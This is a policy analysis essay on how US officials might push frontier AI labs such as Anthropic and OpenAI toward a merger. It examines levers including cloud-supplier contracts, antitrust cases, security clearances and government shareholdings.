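In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately. In return Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Amazon. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported that the deal commits Anthropic to using Amazon's Trainium chips through their fourth generation.

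Anthropic's IPO exhibits cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Estimates in June had put the stake in the mid-to-high teens, so either they were too high or the cap excludes some of Amazon's shares. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, has accepted a different risk, because notes worth $42 billion will cover Anthropic's chip rent, with 9 percent interest that compounds instead of coming due in cash. If Anthropic let the full amount run for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

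Totals for Anthropic's spending commitments vary with what they include. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, highlighted $441 billion of commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion, about a sixth of that amount.

None of this gives Amazon or Google control of Anthropic. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. If enough of them leave, control passes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. Court documents that surfaced in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic at the time, with no votes and no board seat. So Amazon and Google couldn't force Anthropic to merge with a rival if the founders objected.

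### How the labs have spread their suppliers

In early 2025 OpenAI still depended mainly on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Since then each has signed with the other's suppliers.

| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion | $30 billion |
| Amazon | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | Over $100 billion in ten years |
| Google | Cloud contract of undisclosed size | 5 gigawatts, with Broadcom |
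| Others | Oracle, reportedly $300 billion | SpaceX, up to $45 billion |

Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's deals with the two labs are very similar. GeekWire noted that Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, alongside a $100 billion cloud deal, two months before its April agreement with Anthropic. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

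The most unusual of these suppliers is SpaceX, which competes directly with Anthropic. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* listed SpaceX's two Colossus data centers among Anthropic's sources of chips. This seems to be the contract that InterCapital, an investor's blog, described as worth up to $45 billion, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice.

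Having several suppliers helps only if a lab can move its work between them. Amazon's Trainium, Google's chips and Nvidia's chips all need different low-level software, and rewriting it takes skilled engineers months. Anthropic has long run Claude on all three, so it can probably switch more easily than most labs. But no other supplier has 5 gigawatts of spare capacity, so if Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic, the lab would be short of chips for years.

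### What the Federal Trade Commission found in 2025

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied these partnerships before most of their current terms existed. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The staff published their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on January 17, 2025.

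They found that the cloud companies had received more than ordinary investors do. Besides shares and a cut of revenue, the contracts gave them varying rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to exclude competitors. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Partners also exchanged things that outsiders couldn't get, such as discounted chips, intellectual property and confidential business data.

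The staff saw three possible dangers for competition. Other developers might struggle to get chips and engineers, the labs might find it costly to change clouds, and the cloud companies might learn sensitive information about firms they compete with. The commissioners voted unanimously to release the report, but Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman three days later, objected to the part about possible harms.

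OpenAI and Anthropic now sign freely with new suppliers, which has weakened the worry about switching, at least for these two labs. But investment has grown. The partnerships in the study involved a little over $20 billion in total, while Amazon alone pledged up to $75 billion to the two labs in 2026.

The finding about consultation and control is the most useful for judging whether governments could press labs to merge. If a cloud company had a contractual right to object to a lab's major decisions, an official could try to get the company to use it. But that right could only stop a deal, so the company would need different powers to make a lab merge.

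### Pressing a lab through its supplier

An official who wants Anthropic to merge with OpenAI, but controls nothing Anthropic badly needs, could put pressure on Amazon instead. Amazon does control something Anthropic badly needs, and the official could hint that Amazon's federal cloud contracts depend on its help with the merger.

The hyperscalers could lose government business. Microsoft tells shareholders that it earns "substantial revenue" from government contracts, that agencies could suspend or bar it from them, and that they can end some agreements without giving a reason. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

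That is less than OpenAI brought Microsoft in a single quarter of 2026. Microsoft's total federal sales are larger than this contract because other agencies buy from it too, but the comparison shows why a supplier might not give up a lab's business to keep a government customer.

In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud contract, known as JEDI, worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump had pressed the department to favor Microsoft because he disliked Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and the owner of *The Washington Post*. The Pentagon's inspector general could not determine whether the White House had interfered, because the White House limited what officials could tell him. A judge halted the work, and in 2021 the Pentagon canceled the contract and replaced it with the one that the four companies share. Amazon's experience suggests that a hyperscaler can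 sue the government and win back at least part of what it lost.

In February 2026, the Pentagon tried to pressure Anthropic through its suppliers. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google kept offering Claude to their nonmilitary customers.

A supplier may also help the government without being asked. Amazon reportedly gave the White House the jailbreak report that led to the June export order, even though it had a lot to lose if Anthropic's value fell. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its stake, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon may simply have thought the flaw was dangerous.

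If Amazon agreed to press Anthropic to merge, it could deliver new capacity slowly or hold back the part of its investment that it hasn't yet paid. Cutting off chips that Anthropic has already contracted for would invite a lawsuit, lose Amazon revenue and reduce the value of its own stake. Google could hold back its $30 billion. SpaceX could withdraw most easily, because it can end its contract with 90 days' notice, but Anthropic would most likely respond by renting more from the others.

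Amazon would also have to support the merger, or at least accept it. A combined OpenAI and Anthropic would need fewer chips than the two labs need separately, because it would not have to train two competing families of models. It would also have much more bargaining power when its contracts came up for renewal. Amazon owns part of both labs, so a merger would not leave it invested only in the losing side, but its cloud business earns more when the two labs are trying to outspend each other. Microsoft has even less reason to help, because its rights until 2032 concern OpenAI's technology, and it would have to argue over how much of Anthropic's technology they covered.

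### The Google antitrust cases

The Justice Department has won two monopoly cases against Google, one about search and one about advertising technology, and these are a more serious problem for the company than its contracts.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. That November the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic.

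Anthropic asked to be heard and argued that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money, weakening it against larger rivals. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying it might have unintended effects in a fast-changing field. It asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

The government came close to using a case against Google, a cloud supplier, to change who owned a frontier lab. But Google also makes its own models, so the government was trying to loosen the tie between two developers, and it gave up when Anthropic, the smaller one, complained. Antitrust lawyers would have to reverse their usual goal to use such a case to bring labs together.

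Mehta issued his remedies in September 2025. He refused to order the sale of Chrome, but he barred exclusive distribution deals for search and for Google's Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He wrote that the rise of AI chatbots had changed the case. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the next month, seeking stronger remedies.

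In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in April 2025. The Justice Department asked her to force the sale of Google's ad exchange, and she heard closing arguments on remedies that November. An order to sell the exchange would not affect Google's chips, cloud or AI models.

An administration could offer to drop its appeal in the search case in return for a favor from Google. It could not end the case alone, because a large group of states are also plaintiffs. If the administration and Google settled by consent judgment, federal law would require a judge to decide, after a period for public comment, whether the terms served the public interest. That scrutiny would make a secret understanding about Anthropic risky. Google's most natural request would be permission to buy more of Anthropic, which would strengthen Google without creating a national project.

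### SpaceX and xAI

On February 2, 2026, SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, a frontier developer, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. xAI had absorbed X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025.

Musk said the reason for the merger was computing power. He argued that data centers on Earth could not get enough electricity for AI in the long run, and that within two or three years the cheapest place to run AI would be in orbit, where satellites would have constant sunlight. Just before the merger, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites to run AI.

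Money probably mattered at least as much. xAI was reportedly burning through about $1 billion a month, while SpaceX was profitable and preparing to list its shares. The merger let the rocket business and its new shareholders pay for AI development.

US antitrust regulators don't appear to have challenged or delayed the deal. Large mergers normally require a filing with the FTC and the Justice Department and a 30-day wait, but company records in Nevada were dated the same day as the announcement. The most likely explanation is an exemption for deals between companies that the same person already controls. Musk ran both companies before and after the deal, and they had never been rivals, so a lawsuit under the Clayton Act would have had little basis.

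The Pentagon had contracts with both companies, but there is no public evidence that government officials proposed the merger, made it a condition of anything or helped arrange it.

Combining with SpaceX gave officials a new way to press xAI, because SpaceX depends on NASA and the Pentagon far more than xAI ever did. They can now threaten its rocket contracts, but they have limited freedom to cancel them. When Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and the administration reviewed them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had concluded most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to end.

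### Would the field consolidate without any pressure?

The need for computing power has already led to consolidation among smaller labs. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. A few months later, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. None of the three deals was formally an acquisition. In each case, a company with promising researchers could not afford the computing power it needed to keep up and turned to a large cloud company.

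The SpaceX deal followed the same logic, although it left the number of frontier developers unchanged because Musk had controlled xAI from the start. Labs short of money have joined companies that own data centers or have cash rather than each other, since combining two labs that both need chips doesn't solve the shortage.

OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed separate so far because the large cloud companies keep funding them. Amazon and Microsoft seem to prefer holding a share in each lab to backing only one, and Google prefers to support a competitor while it builds its own models. A government would find it hard to reverse those choices by threatening any one supplier.

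These partnerships depend on the labs' sales continuing to grow. If Anthropic's sales stopped rising, it would still owe rent on chips it had ordered years ahead, and its largest creditors would include companies that could easily absorb it. Amazon might then forgive the rent in exchange for the company, and Microsoft could do the same with OpenAI. Washington could reduce the number of independent labs by not suing to block these acquisitions, without pressing anyone to merge. It would have little say over which cloud provider ended up with the models unless it was willing to block the other buyers.

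## Security clearances: the 2025 action against SentinelOne

Amazon and Microsoft also run separate cloud regions for classified government work, and a lab can sell its models to military and intelligence customers through them. But the lab's own engineers need security clearances to work on those systems, and only the federal government can grant them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because of a man it had hired. The order did the company little harm, partly because few of its staff had clearances.

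### Personal and facility clearances

A personal clearance lets one person see classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. The Energy Department has its own versions, called L and Q, for nuclear secrets. Investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, and an agency then judges the results against 13 guidelines. Applicants generally have to be US citizens, and an employer with classified work has to sponsor them.

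A facility clearance covers the company, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants it to Pentagon contractors. To get one, a company needs a sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor that already has a clearance, to confirm that the company must see classified information to do a particular job. DCSA then examines who owns and runs the company, and clears its most senior official and its security officer. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months.

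A company still depends on its sponsor after it receives a clearance. If it runs out of classified contracts, DCSA can end the clearance without alleging wrongdoing.

### Foreign owners, and what a merger reopens

Cleared companies also have to disclose "foreign ownership, control or influence". On a standard form, they report any foreign holder of 5 percent or more of their shares, foreign directors, debts to foreigners, and whether 30 percent or more of their revenue comes from abroad. A company that reports one of these can still get a clearance, but DCSA may require safeguards that depend on the foreign owner's power:

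| Foreign owner's position | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | The board formally promises to keep the owner away from classified information |
| A board seat, but not control | A security control agreement, which adds a cleared American director from outside the company |
| Control | A special security agreement, in which such outside directors outnumber the owner's, or a proxy agreement, in which cleared Americans vote the owner's shares |

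Leading AI developers have raised a lot of money abroad. The Japanese investor SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, well over the reporting threshold. The developers also sell worldwide, so some probably exceed the revenue threshold too.

When a cleared company merges, it has to report the change of ownership, and DCSA reviews the new corporate family as a whole. A new parent must either get a clearance at the same level or formally exclude itself from its subsidiary's classified work. New senior officials need personal clearances. If DCSA finds unresolved foreign influence, it can invalidate the company's clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts until it fixes the problem.

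If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, each company's classified work would depend on a review of the other's shareholders. Officials could speed up or delay that review depending on whether they favored the merger. This would help them encourage or discourage a deal the labs already wanted, but it would give them no leverage over a lab that refused to merge, because that lab would never need the review.

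### The memorandum on Chris Krebs

Chris Krebs was the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian computer networks. Trump appointed him in 2018 and fired him in November 2020, after Krebs refused to support the false claim that the presidential election had been stolen. By 2025 Krebs was SentinelOne's chief intelligence and public policy officer.

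On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, which accused Krebs of suppressing conservative opinions. It told agencies to revoke his clearance and to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", while officials reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest. Trump did not accuse SentinelOne of mishandling secrets, and he left its federal contracts alone.

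SentinelOne replied the same day with *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025), which reported that fewer than 10 of its employees had clearances and that the company did not expect a material effect on its business. It had about 2,800 employees at the time. Most federal agencies use security software on unclassified networks, where the seller's staff don't need clearances.

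Investors were more worried. The shares fell 7 percent the next day, more than those of similar companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025). But the S&P 500 also fell about 3.5 percent that day. A month earlier, a weak sales forecast had cut SentinelOne's share price by 16 percent, Reuters' *SentinelOne issues dour revenue forecasts, shares slump* reported.

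SentinelOne's sales kept growing. Its *Revenue increased 23% year-over-year* (2025) is weak evidence of this because it covers the quarter that ended on April 30, and only three weeks of that quarter came after the memorandum. The full fiscal year is better evidence, with revenue of about $1 billion, up from $821 million the year before.

Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum. According to SecurityWeek, he told colleagues that the decision was his alone and said, "This is my fight, not the company's." In an interview quoted by The Record, he compared his treatment to the administration's campaign against law firms. Other large cybersecurity companies said almost nothing in public.

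SentinelOne did not sue. Neither the company nor the administration appears to have announced how the review of its clearances ended.

SentinelOne lost a senior executive because of the memorandum, whether or not that was the aim. An AI lab under similar pressure might also part with someone the administration disliked, since that is quick and does the company fairly little harm. Suspending fewer than 10 clearances would not come close to forcing a lab to give up its independence, which is a much larger concession.

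### The orders against law firms

Trump had already used clearances against law firms with ties to his opponents. In March and April 2025 he signed orders that suspended their lawyers' clearances, limited their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure requirement was probably the most dangerous to the firms, because it threatened their clients.

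Several firms settled. Paul Weiss promised $40 million in free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Skadden promised at least $100 million. The Hill reported that at least seven more firms made similar promises without receiving an order.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won. Howell (2025) wrote in the first ruling, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, that no president had ever issued orders of this kind. The other three judges, two of them appointed by a Republican president, also found the orders unconstitutional. They blocked the orders in full, including the parts on clearances.

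The settlements show that the threat of such an order can be enough to win concessions, but law firms are unusually easy to threaten. Their lawyers need to meet officials, and a partner who fears for a client can take that client to another firm within days. Most of an AI lab's customers don't care whether its staff can enter a federal building. The firms also agreed to do some free work, and none had to merge.

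### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

The clearance parts of these rulings are the most likely to be overturned on appeal, because of a 1988 Supreme Court decision. The Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a base in Washington State that serviced Trident nuclear submarines, because of past convictions and a drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. Egan appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court ruled, five to three, that the board could not review the reasons for the denial.

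Justice Harry Blackmun gave several reasons for this. Nobody has a right to a clearance. The Constitution gives the president, as commander in chief, the power to control secrets, and that power doesn't depend on Congress. A clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, which outsiders are badly placed to check. The rules also tell officials to refuse a clearance in doubtful cases, and a judge who demanded proof of a risk would be reversing that rule.

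Lower courts have read *Egan* broadly. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on it to reject a claim that the Homeland Security Department had stalled a man's clearance in retaliation for discrimination complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

But *Egan* concerned a review board's statutory powers, so it left some room for constitutional claims, though FEDweek described that room as very narrow. One appeals court has allowed constitutional challenges to how an agency gathers information about applicants, rather than to its final judgment.

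Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, is testing the limits of this power in court. The administration revoked his clearance in 2025. That December, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore it, finding that the government had acted out of "retribution", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025). The Justice Department agreed to comply while it appealed, but left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons.

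The D.C. Circuit heard Zaid's case together with the law firms' on May 14, 2026. It had scheduled 40 minutes for the firms' case, but the argument took about two hours, much of it on clearances, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that the government's lawyer said courts could never review a revocation, even if the president had acted because of someone's race or religion, or because the person had refused to pay a $1 million bribe.

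If the court accepts that, the president could also revoke a lab's clearances because it had refused to merge, and the lab could not sue to get them back. Officials might even state the reason openly, since they would have no need to hide it.

Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, answered that agencies had made clearance decisions one person at a time since World War II. These orders instead suspended everyone at a firm at once, he said, including lawyers about to serve as military reservists, according to The Texas Lawbook. On this view, a judge can strike down a blanket suspension without second-guessing any official's judgment about a particular person. The same argument would cover a lab, but it would be less useful if officials reviewed the lab's cleared staff individually and found a reason to reject each of them.

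Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the September ruling against Anthropic, is on the three-judge panel. She asked whether precedent lets the court decide the clearance question, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The panel does not appear to have ruled yet.

### What an AI lab would lose

AI developers use clearances mainly to run models for the military and intelligence agencies and to work with the Energy Department's national laboratories, three of which design and maintain nuclear weapons.

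Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Scientists at the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. When OpenAI announced the arrangement in January 2025, it said researchers with clearances would advise on safety. Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency since 2024 to test Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and in 2025 the two built a classifier to detect dangerous conversations on the subject.

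Much of the other work with the national laboratories is unclassified. Thousands of their scientists use commercial models for ordinary research, and the developers' staff don't need clearances to support them.

The national laboratories have data and simulations that the developers can't easily get elsewhere. CSIS pointed to decades of unpublished scientific data, and to simulations of nuclear reactions and materials that could produce new training data. A developer that lost its clearances would lose access to the classified part. That might hurt its science products a little, but it is hard to see how it would affect a coding assistant. The funding is also small. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry, a tiny fraction of what the developers spend on computing power.

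None of the five developers publishes how many of its staff have clearances. If Anthropic had 200 cleared staff, they would be under 4 percent of its 5,300 employees. The Pentagon agreement was worth less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue when the dispute began. Nearly all of its commercial business would survive if all 200 lost their clearances.

If Anthropic lost its clearances, the government would lose too. Officials can't tell uncleared engineers which nuclear facts a model must not reveal, so Anthropic would find it harder to build the filters they want. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon relied partly on cleared OpenAI staff to watch how the military used its models. If the Pentagon pulled their clearances, it would remove a safeguard that OpenAI cited when it defended the deal. An official who wanted fewer limits on military AI might find removing it more useful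 than a merger.

### If frontier research itself needed clearances

Clearances would matter far more if the government required them for building frontier models, and not just for serving secret customers.

At present the US government mostly can't classify research that AI developers do on their own. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A training method that Anthropic develops with its own money doesn't qualify. The main exception is nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, or the developers could agree by contract to secrecy rules in return for money or computing power.

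Either would probably reduce the number of places where frontier research happens. Researchers would need Top Secret clearances, which often take most of a year, and government-approved secure buildings. Most foreign researchers would have to leave the work, as the June 2026 export order briefly required at Anthropic. A small developer might never find a sponsor.

The agency choosing the sponsors would then have leverage to demand a merger. It could approve two sites for five developers and let them work out how to share. Unlike Commerce's letters, a refusal would cut off a developer's main business, and the developer could not go to another agency or, in practice, move abroad. The labs would fight such a law in Congress, and many of their researchers might change fields or countries rather than work under it.

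CSIS recommended a much milder version, in which the most sensitive scientific data stays inside the national laboratories. It warned that where commercial AI work is done close to nuclear research, hackers seeking AI secrets could also obtain nuclear-related intelligence, though it thought the higher stakes might deter some of them.

The nuclear laboratories are an awkward precedent for merging AI developers. The government pays for all of their weapons work, owns the sites and decides who gets a clearance, so it could have combined them at any time. Instead, it set up Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, and it has kept both ever since.

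## Government shareholdings: from Intel to the offer of a stake in OpenAI

The federal government owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, but outside a crisis it has seldom owned shares in ordinary companies. That changed in the summer of 2025, and by November 2026 it held stakes in 40 companies. By then, both President Trump and OpenAI had raised the idea of adding AI developers. Shares usually carry a vote on mergers, which the government doesn't get from a contract, a license or a permit.

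### Intel

On August 7, 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Fifteen days later, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department for $8.9 billion, which made the government its largest shareholder with 9.9 percent. Much of the money was unpaid grants that the government had promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026).

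The government paid $20.47 a share for its Intel stake when the market price was $24.80, a total discount of about $1.9 billion. It received no board seat and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. Intel delivered about two-thirds of the shares immediately, and the rest are in escrow until the company meets milestones in a Pentagon chip program. In return, the Commerce Department gave up its rights to reclaim, or share the profits from, $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid.

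The agreement does restrict what Intel can do with its businesses. The government also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5 percent, about 240 million shares, at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing arm falls below 51 percent. In July 2026, when the shares traded at about $97, selling that arm would have cost Intel's other shareholders roughly $18.5 billion through the warrant. That cost discourages a sale without any official having to forbid it.

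An Intel shareholder has sued over the deal. Courts in Delaware, where Intel is incorporated, rarely second-guess a board unless the directors had a personal interest in the decision or acted in bad faith. Trump's call for Tan's resignation gives a plaintiff an argument, but Tan was only one director, and the others could reply that Intel needed the money.

Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and needed the grants that the Commerce Department was holding. The department could therefore get shares in return for money Intel already expected. No frontier AI developer is waiting for a federal payment close to the size of those grants.

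### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share gives a government a veto over specified decisions at a company, however small its shareholding. The Trump administration got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company for $14.9 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January, using a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president stop foreign takeovers on security grounds.

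The government paid nothing for the share. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production or jobs abroad, cut the investment that Nippon promised, or make certain acquisitions. It also needs consent to close or idle plants before agreed dates. Trump holds these powers while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments then take them over.

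The administration invoked the veto within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and it dropped the plan. In *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, Lincicome (2026) called the plant "antiquated" and said the intervention corrupted the business.

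Trump got this veto because two companies wanted to merge and needed his permission. The law he used covers only foreign buyers, so he couldn't use it to demand a golden share if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to merge. The Justice Department could still threaten an antitrust suit.

### Forty companies

The portfolio grew quickly. In early June 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted stakes in more than 20 companies (DeHaven, 2026, *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*). In July the Council on Foreign Relations listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, a third of it in Intel (*Washington’s Growing Portfolio*). Lincicome, also at Cato, reported 31 deals in August, and Klaassen cited Cato's figure of 40 companies in November.

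CFR counts announced deals that involve ownership or something close to it, and its 30 come from four agencies, while Cato's 31 came from three. Both lists include arrangements that a stricter count might omit. For example, nine quantum computing deals that Commerce announced in a single week were closer to term sheets than to signed contracts. But the difference between 30 in July and 40 in November probably reflects new deals more than differences in method.

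Of these agencies, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to own shares, and Congress gave it that power for projects abroad. The Commerce Department has relied on the CHIPS Act for more than a dozen deals, though the act doesn't expressly mention shareholding. A defense bill pending in the summer of 2026 would have given the Pentagon explicit authority to own shares for the first time.

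The help officials gave Intel after buying the shares may matter more to AI developers than the terms of the purchase. According to Lincicome, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, and Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption. Ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which surprised Intel's own executives. Nvidia and SpaceX reportedly came under similar pressure before their own agreements with Intel.

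Intel's promise that the government would be a passive shareholder did not cover the officials' use of tariffs. They controlled tariffs anyway, and the shareholding gave them a reason to use tariffs for Intel's benefit.

### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Four people told the Washington Examiner that the remark surprised some of the leading firms (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

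OpenAI's Sam Altman had been raising the idea of a government stake with the administration since early 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, every leading US developer would contribute the same share to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion at its valuation at the time, and would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation.

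The talks about a government stake in OpenAI were "conceptual", and the plan might need an act of Congress. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the plan looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). At the time, the government was still deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely.

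OpenAI may also have wanted to head off a larger government stake. Sen. Bernie Sanders had just published a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would take 50 percent of companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. They would pay this one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares outstanding would give the Treasury 100 new ones, halving every existing shareholder's percentage. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from about 26 percent to 13.

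The new shares would have to match each existing class of stock. Anthropic's founders and Mark Zuckerberg control their companies through special classes with extra votes, and the government would get half the shares in those classes too. A founder with 60 percent of the votes would end up with 30 percent. The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, which would take Google DeepMind out of Alphabet and SpaceXAI out of SpaceX.

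Anthropic's position is less clear. In June it published policy proposals that mentioned sovereign wealth funds and accounts that would give people capital before AI displaces their jobs. Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic's view that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior". But the company has not publicly offered any shares. After the report about OpenAI, an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, and the company declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*.

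The administration had not settled on a plan either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put any AI shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick wanted a wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea. Congress has not passed Sanders's bill, and no frontier developer appears to have given the government shares by early December.

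A deal would be difficult partly because of its cost. To buy 5 percent each of OpenAI and Anthropic at their latest valuations, the government would need $137.5 billion, about five times the total CFR counted for all 30 deals. So the companies would have to give the shares away, or Congress would have to take them.

Semafor suggested that the June export order against Anthropic could be a stepping stone to government equity. That is plausible, because the administration has traded permissions for ownership before. An official with a license to offer would also find it easier to ask for a stake than for a merger, because the lab could hand over shares without finding a partner or giving up its independence.

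### What a stake could do about a merger

Once a board has approved a merger, holders of a majority of the outstanding shares normally have to vote for it. The effect of a government holding depends on its size and on any special rights attached to it:

| Government holding | Could it stop a merger? | Could it bring one about? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, ordinary votes | Only if the vote is very close | No |
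| Golden share | Yes, if the veto covers mergers | Only by withholding consent to other things |
| 50 percent | Yes | Nearly, with a cooperative board and one more vote |
| 5 percent of several rivals | Only if a vote is very close | No, but the government could profit from one |

With a 5 percent stake, the government would decide a shareholder vote only if the other shareholders in favor held more than 45 percent but no more than 50 percent of all the votes. That is unlikely at Anthropic, where the founders control the company, or at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints the board. If the terms copied Intel's, the government would have to vote with the board anyway.

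A golden share would matter more, though a veto over mergers could only block one. To push a lab into a merger, officials would need a veto over something the lab has to do often, such as issuing new shares. If OpenAI had needed federal consent for its fundraising in November, an official could have withheld it until the company opened talks with a rival. OpenAI would probably have had a weaker case in court than a company refused an export license, because it would have agreed to the veto. So it is hard to see why OpenAI would sign such a clause unless it already badly needed something from the government.

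With the 50 percent stake proposed in Sanders's bill, the government could block any merger but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to approve one. It would also need the approval of the board, where its representatives would probably hold about half the seats. A company that paid too little of the tax would owe more shares as a penalty, raising the government's stake to as much as 60 percent. The government would then have enough votes to choose the board and approve a merger by itself.

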